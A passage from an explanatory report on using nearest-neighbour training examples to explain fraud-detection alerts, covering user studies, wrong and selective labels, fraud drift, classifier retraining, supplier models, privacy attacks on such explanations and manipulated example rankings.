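Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether they knew each class, and found that familiarity made little difference to accuracy. With neighbours, accuracy on ImageNet was 76.46% for familiar classes and 74.32% for unfamiliar ones. On dogs it was 56.35% for familiar breeds and 57.75% for unfamiliar ones, so not knowing the breeds doesn't easily explain why people did badly.

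Knowing which features separate a breed from similar ones probably matters more than recognising its name. Chen and colleagues' participants used this kind of knowledge to decide whether a difference in age or working hours made a neighbour irrelevant. Adjusted neighbours helped more than unadjusted ones in the house-price and salary experiments on Comparables XAI, perhaps because the adjustments supplied such knowledge where participants lacked it.

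The explanation with the best direct evidence is how the examples were selected. In the dog experiment and the 2022 follow-up, every neighbour had the predicted label, so people saw no examples of the alternatives. The people who caught errors in the income and heartbeat experiments saw neighbours of any label. Those experiments differ in many other ways, but the bird experiment that showed neighbours from probable classes kept the task the same. Seeing rival species more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, though they also rejected more correct predictions.

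No experiment has tested whether fraud analysts decide better when they see similar payments of any label or only similar frauds. A bank could test this by showing some analysts the five training payments nearest to the one under review and others the five nearest frauds, then comparing how many frauds each group blocks and how many false alarms it clears.

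## Keeping the set of examples accurate, current and private

A set of examples in real use keeps changing, whereas experiments on neighbours use a fixed set whose labels nobody revises. In fraud detection, for example, customers dispute payments months later, thieves switch methods and the bank retrains its classifier. The stored payments also belong to real people, who may not want strangers to see them.

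### Wrong labels

Suppose the customer who reported payment A as fraud finds out that her son made it with her permission. The bank changes A's label to legitimate, and the vote for fraud falls by A's weight. The last column shows what would happen if the bank had instead cleared B by mistake.

| Rule | Original vote | A relabelled legitimate | B relabelled fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
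| Inverse distance | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian, width 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian, width 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With inverse-distance weights, correcting one label turns mild support for the alert into strong evidence against it, although the number of frauds among the nearest 75 payments only drops from 30 to 29. The bank can't recheck every label, so it should start with the payments that receive the most total weight over a month of alerts.

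The classifier's score stays at 0.82 after the correction because the network learned from the old label and nobody has retrained it. The bank should therefore store both labels, the corrected one for the analyst and the original for anyone studying what the classifier learned.

Some labels are wrong only because they are recent. A payment from last week may be labelled legitimate because the customer hasn't read the statement yet. If the bank waits 90 days before it adds payments to the case base, it avoids many of these errors but has no examples of the newest frauds. If it added confirmed frauds at once and everything else after 90 days, claims about how often similar payments were fraudulent would be less reliable, because every recent case would be a fraud. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) warns of a related problem with classifiers, which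 is that a new type of fraud goes unnoticed for as long as it takes to label the first examples.

### Labels that exist only for some cases

A payment often has no reliable label because nobody checked it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term selective labels for data in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

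*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains that investigators can contact only the few cardholders with the riskiest transactions each day. Suppose 1,000 past payments resemble the new one. Investigators checked the 100 with the highest risk scores and found 40 frauds, while another 18 went unnoticed among the other 900. The true fraud rate is 5.8%, but a case base of only checked payments would give 40%, and one that treated unchecked payments as legitimate would give 4%.

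The 40% figure still fairly describes similar payments that investigators chose to check. That may be what the analyst needs for a flagged payment, if the bank still chooses which payments to check in the same way.

A bank that automatically blocks suspicious payments has the opposite gap. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes fraud systems in which nobody verifies the payments classified as fraud, while the true labels of the others eventually become known. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, those labels are the classifier's own past predictions. If payment A was labelled this way, it is no evidence that the new alert is right. Without A, the inverse-distance vote is 0.30.

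Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to check only the riskiest cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who always investigate the claims with the highest predictions, and never those with the lowest, may end up with inconsistent learning and poorer fraud detection. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites an experiment on card data in which choosing the most suspicious cases helped the classifier learn the most. Random checks are inefficient. Only about 0.2% of transactions in the 2018 study were fraudulent, so checking 1,000 at random would turn up about two frauds. But checking more high-scoring payments can't improve the estimated share of fraud among the neighbours of low-scoring ones, so the bank also needs to check at least a small random sample of low-scoring payments. If it checks one in 50 of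 them, each checked payment should count 50 times in the vote.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. For example, reweighting can't help with a kind of payment the bank has never checked. They propose filling in some of the missing labels from experts' decisions, in cases where the experts are consistent. If the bank did this, its screen should mark those labels "presumed", because nobody observed the outcomes.

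The same gap affects the bank's tests of its neighbours against past outcomes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites medical research showing that estimates of a model's performance can be very inaccurate if they use only patients with known outcomes.

### When fraud changes

Fraudsters keep changing their methods until detection systems miss them again, and sometimes the new payments look unlike anything in the case base. The bank can detect this with the 10,000 nearest-neighbour distances it saved to calculate percentiles. If payments haven't changed, about half of new alerts should be farther from their closest match than the old median distance. If 65% of this month's 1,000 alerts are, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points.

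In other cases, payments look the same but turn out differently than before. A foreign shop that thieves used last year may have tightened its checks, so most night-time payments there are now genuine. The distances would still look normal, and the problem would appear only in the outcomes. For example, alerts with a vote of about 0.40 might be fraud only 10% of the time. Because labels arrive late, the bank may not notice for months.

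*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* suggests that evidence about individual predictions could help staff notice when such changes have made a classifier unreliable. Staff can't get this warning from a case base fixed at training, like the one in that paper, so the bank has to keep adding new cases.

It can also make old cases count less, for example by halving a payment's raw weight for every year of its age. If payment A were two years old and the other four were new, A's raw weight would fall from 5 to 1.25 and the inverse-distance vote from 0.60 to 0.41. This suits a claim about outcomes, but it makes the weights less faithful to the classifier unless the classifier discounts old cases in the same way. Deleting old cases is riskier because an old type of fraud can return.

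### When the classifier changes

Retraining can change an alert's neighbours overnight. It can also break the search without any visible error if the software embeds new payments with the new network but compares them with stored embeddings from the old one.

In the earlier two-number embedding, the new payment was at (0.38, 0.00). Suppose the retrained network is identical except that it produces the two numbers in the other order, and its output layer is adjusted to match. Every score stays the same, but the new payment is now at (0.00, 0.38). When it is compared with the old stored embeddings, payment D becomes the closest match, at a distance of 0.26, and A drops to third, at 0.69. The screen would still look normal. To catch this error, the bank can embed a few stored payments again and check that each is at a distance of zero from its own stored embedding.

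The bank should run 1,000 old alerts through both versions before it switches, and count how many of the five neighbours the versions share for each alert. If the change is large, the bank should tell analysts before they see it on their screens.

For every explanation, the bank should record:

- the version of the classifier and the layer that supplied the embedding
- the formulas for distance and weight
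- the version of the case base, including its labels on that day
- the payments on the screen, with their distances and scores

If the bank doesn't save the examples shown with each prediction, it can't reconstruct what the analyst saw when a customer complains a year later about a blocked card. A new search would use the current classifier and labels, and could return five different payments.

### Classifiers bought from a supplier

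Dodge points out that explaining a prediction with training examples requires access to the training data and permission to show it. A bank that buys its classifier often has neither, so it searches its own records instead.

Those records can support a claim about outcomes just as well, and perhaps better, because they describe the bank's own customers. They are much weaker evidence of what the classifier learned. Suppose the supplier trained it on payments from 20 other banks, where thieves had used a scheme that has never occurred at this bank. The new payment might score 0.82 because it fits that scheme, while its neighbours at this bank are all legitimate. The analyst could easily mistake the alert for a false alarm.

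The bank can still run its old payments through the classifier and show their scores. If the supplier provides embeddings, the bank can also see which payments the classifier treats as alike. The classifier's mistakes on these payments, which it wasn't trained on, are a better guide to how it will do on new payments than its mistakes on training examples, because a large network gets most of its training examples right.

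A supplier may also update the classifier without telling anyone. The bank can detect a new version by scoring the same 500 payments every week and checking whether the scores change. It could put this note on the screen: "These are our own past payments. The supplier trained the classifier on other data."

A supplier might agree to search its training data for the bank, but the bank would normally have to hand over the customer's record. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to retrieve the nearest accepted case from a database without revealing the query to the database's owner. Two further versions also protect the rest of the database to varying degrees, but none of the versions protects the person whose record is returned.

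### What real records reveal

Deleting names from the examples is not enough to keep them private. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) defines quasi-identifiers as details that can identify someone in combination, though not on their own. Someone who knows that a colleague paid €940 to a foreign shop at 02:50 would recognise payment A and learn that it was fraud.

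An outsider with access to the explanations can also test whether a particular record is in the training set. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, did this with data on heart disease and incomes. They submitted a record, asked for its nearest training examples and checked whether the same record came back. This test was right every time, for all 18 combinations of dataset and classifier. This is expected, because a stored record is always its own nearest neighbour and they had removed duplicates. The attacker must already know the whole record, but may learn something new from its presence, such as that the person took part in a study of heart patients.

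Müssener and colleagues also recovered training records that the attacker didn't know. They used DiCE, which explains a prediction by showing cases that received the opposite prediction, and set it to return only real training records. Every record they recovered was therefore genuine, though some training records never appeared. They did not run this attack on nearest neighbours, but a list of neighbours also reveals stored records directly.

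In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick studied explanations that show the most influential training examples. They trained simple classifiers on about 2,000 records each. The table's middle columns show how often a training record appeared in its own explanation, and the last column shows how much of the training set a more elaborate attack recovered.

| Dataset | One example shown | Five examples shown | Training set recovered |
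|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish photographs | 16% | 24% | 99.4% |
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 4.0% |
| Incomes | 10% | 21% | 4.6% |

The number of records that the elaborate attack can recover depends on the number of fields, which was 2,048 for the photographs and 104 or 127 for the other records. This limit does not apply to nearest neighbours, because every stored payment is the closest match for a query identical to it. A bank that shows nearest neighbours as explanations is therefore not protected by having only 50 fields.

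Unusual people were often more exposed. When five examples were shown, every hospital patient under 10 appeared in their own explanation, although each run included only about four such children. But in the income data, people under 20 appeared in theirs only 1% of the time.

Fraud analysts can already see many payment records, so the privacy risk is greater if the bank sends examples to customers or stores its explanations carelessly. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In several, the attacker reconstructs a person's details from a leaked explanation of that person's own case. With a leaked list of neighbours, the attacker would not need to reconstruct anything, and five other customers would be exposed too. The bank's log should therefore store the payments' reference numbers instead of copies, even though deleting a customer's record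 would then leave a gap in the log.

### Less revealing examples

The bank can restrict who may search, how often, and which fields they see. These limits don't make the explanation less faithful, because the list of examples stays the same. But limiting searches doesn't help once someone has stolen a stored report, and Oksuz and colleagues found that no defence works against every kind of attack.

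Another option is to show ranges instead of exact values. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person's quasi-identifiers match those of at least k − 1 other people. Payment A might become "€500 to €1,000, abroad, after midnight", as long as payments by enough other customers fit that description. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, found that applying k-anonymity only to the explanations, instead of the whole dataset, gave better explanations. The explanation still loses some accuracy, because the distance of 0.2 was calculated for the exact payment and the range may include payments that the classifier scores quite differently. If every customer in the group was a fraud victim, the range also reveals that each of them was one.

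Showing only a few typical payments, or prototypes, exposes fewer customers' data. The bank could ask those customers for permission, or use averages that don't match any real customer's record. However, typical examples explain little about the individual case.

Synthetic examples are artificial records that imitate real ones. The classifier can score them, so they can show how it treats a certain kind of payment. But they have no outcomes, so a synthetic payment labeled "fraud" is not evidence that any similar payment was fraudulent. Synthetic examples are not automatically private either. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (2023) notes that a generator that fits its data too closely can produce records that single out real people, typically unusual ones. Babaei, Wang and Lautraite applied attacks on synthetic data to counterfactuals in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals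 by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026). They could infer who was in the training data from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model.

The bank could also show only a count, with random noise added to hide any one customer's effect on it. At a fairly strict setting of differential privacy, the standard method for this, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 payments. That is an error of about four percentage points for 30 frauds out of 75, which an analyst can tolerate, but 57 points for two frauds out of five. Each further search weakens the protection.

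### Manipulated lists

People can manipulate example rankings. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) shows that altering either the query or a stored item can raise or lower that item's rank in an image search. A fraudster controls the details of a new payment and perhaps some of the stored ones, and bank staff control the labels and the distance formula.

A dishonest model builder can also manipulate estimates of influence. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) tried to train classifiers so that a randomly chosen training image would rank as the most influential. On three datasets, they succeeded in 64% to 88% of attempts, with accuracy falling by no more than three percentage points. They also proved that this manipulation is impossible for some examples.

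According to Yadav and colleagues, an auditor who can submit test cases can expose invented influence scores, but needs access to the training pipeline or its logs to discover that someone manipulated the training. A bank that buys its classifier usually has neither. If several organisations train a classifier together, any of them might try to exaggerate its contribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely considered this.

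The most useful check on lists of neighbours is to have a separate team rebuild a sample of past lists from the recorded versions. Any difference means the records are incomplete or someone altered the list. The bank can also watch for stored payments that suddenly start to appear beside many alerts, and for neighbours that are close in the embedding but differ in almost every recorded field. Both can have innocent causes, so they justify a closer look but don't prove tampering.

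The labels of a query's neighbours in the network's earlier layers sometimes reveal that the query has been manipulated. Papernot and McDaniel found that these labels varied more for manipulated images than for ordinary ones. This check is less likely to work when the manipulation also brings in neighbours of the wrong class, as in the first-layer attack described earlier.
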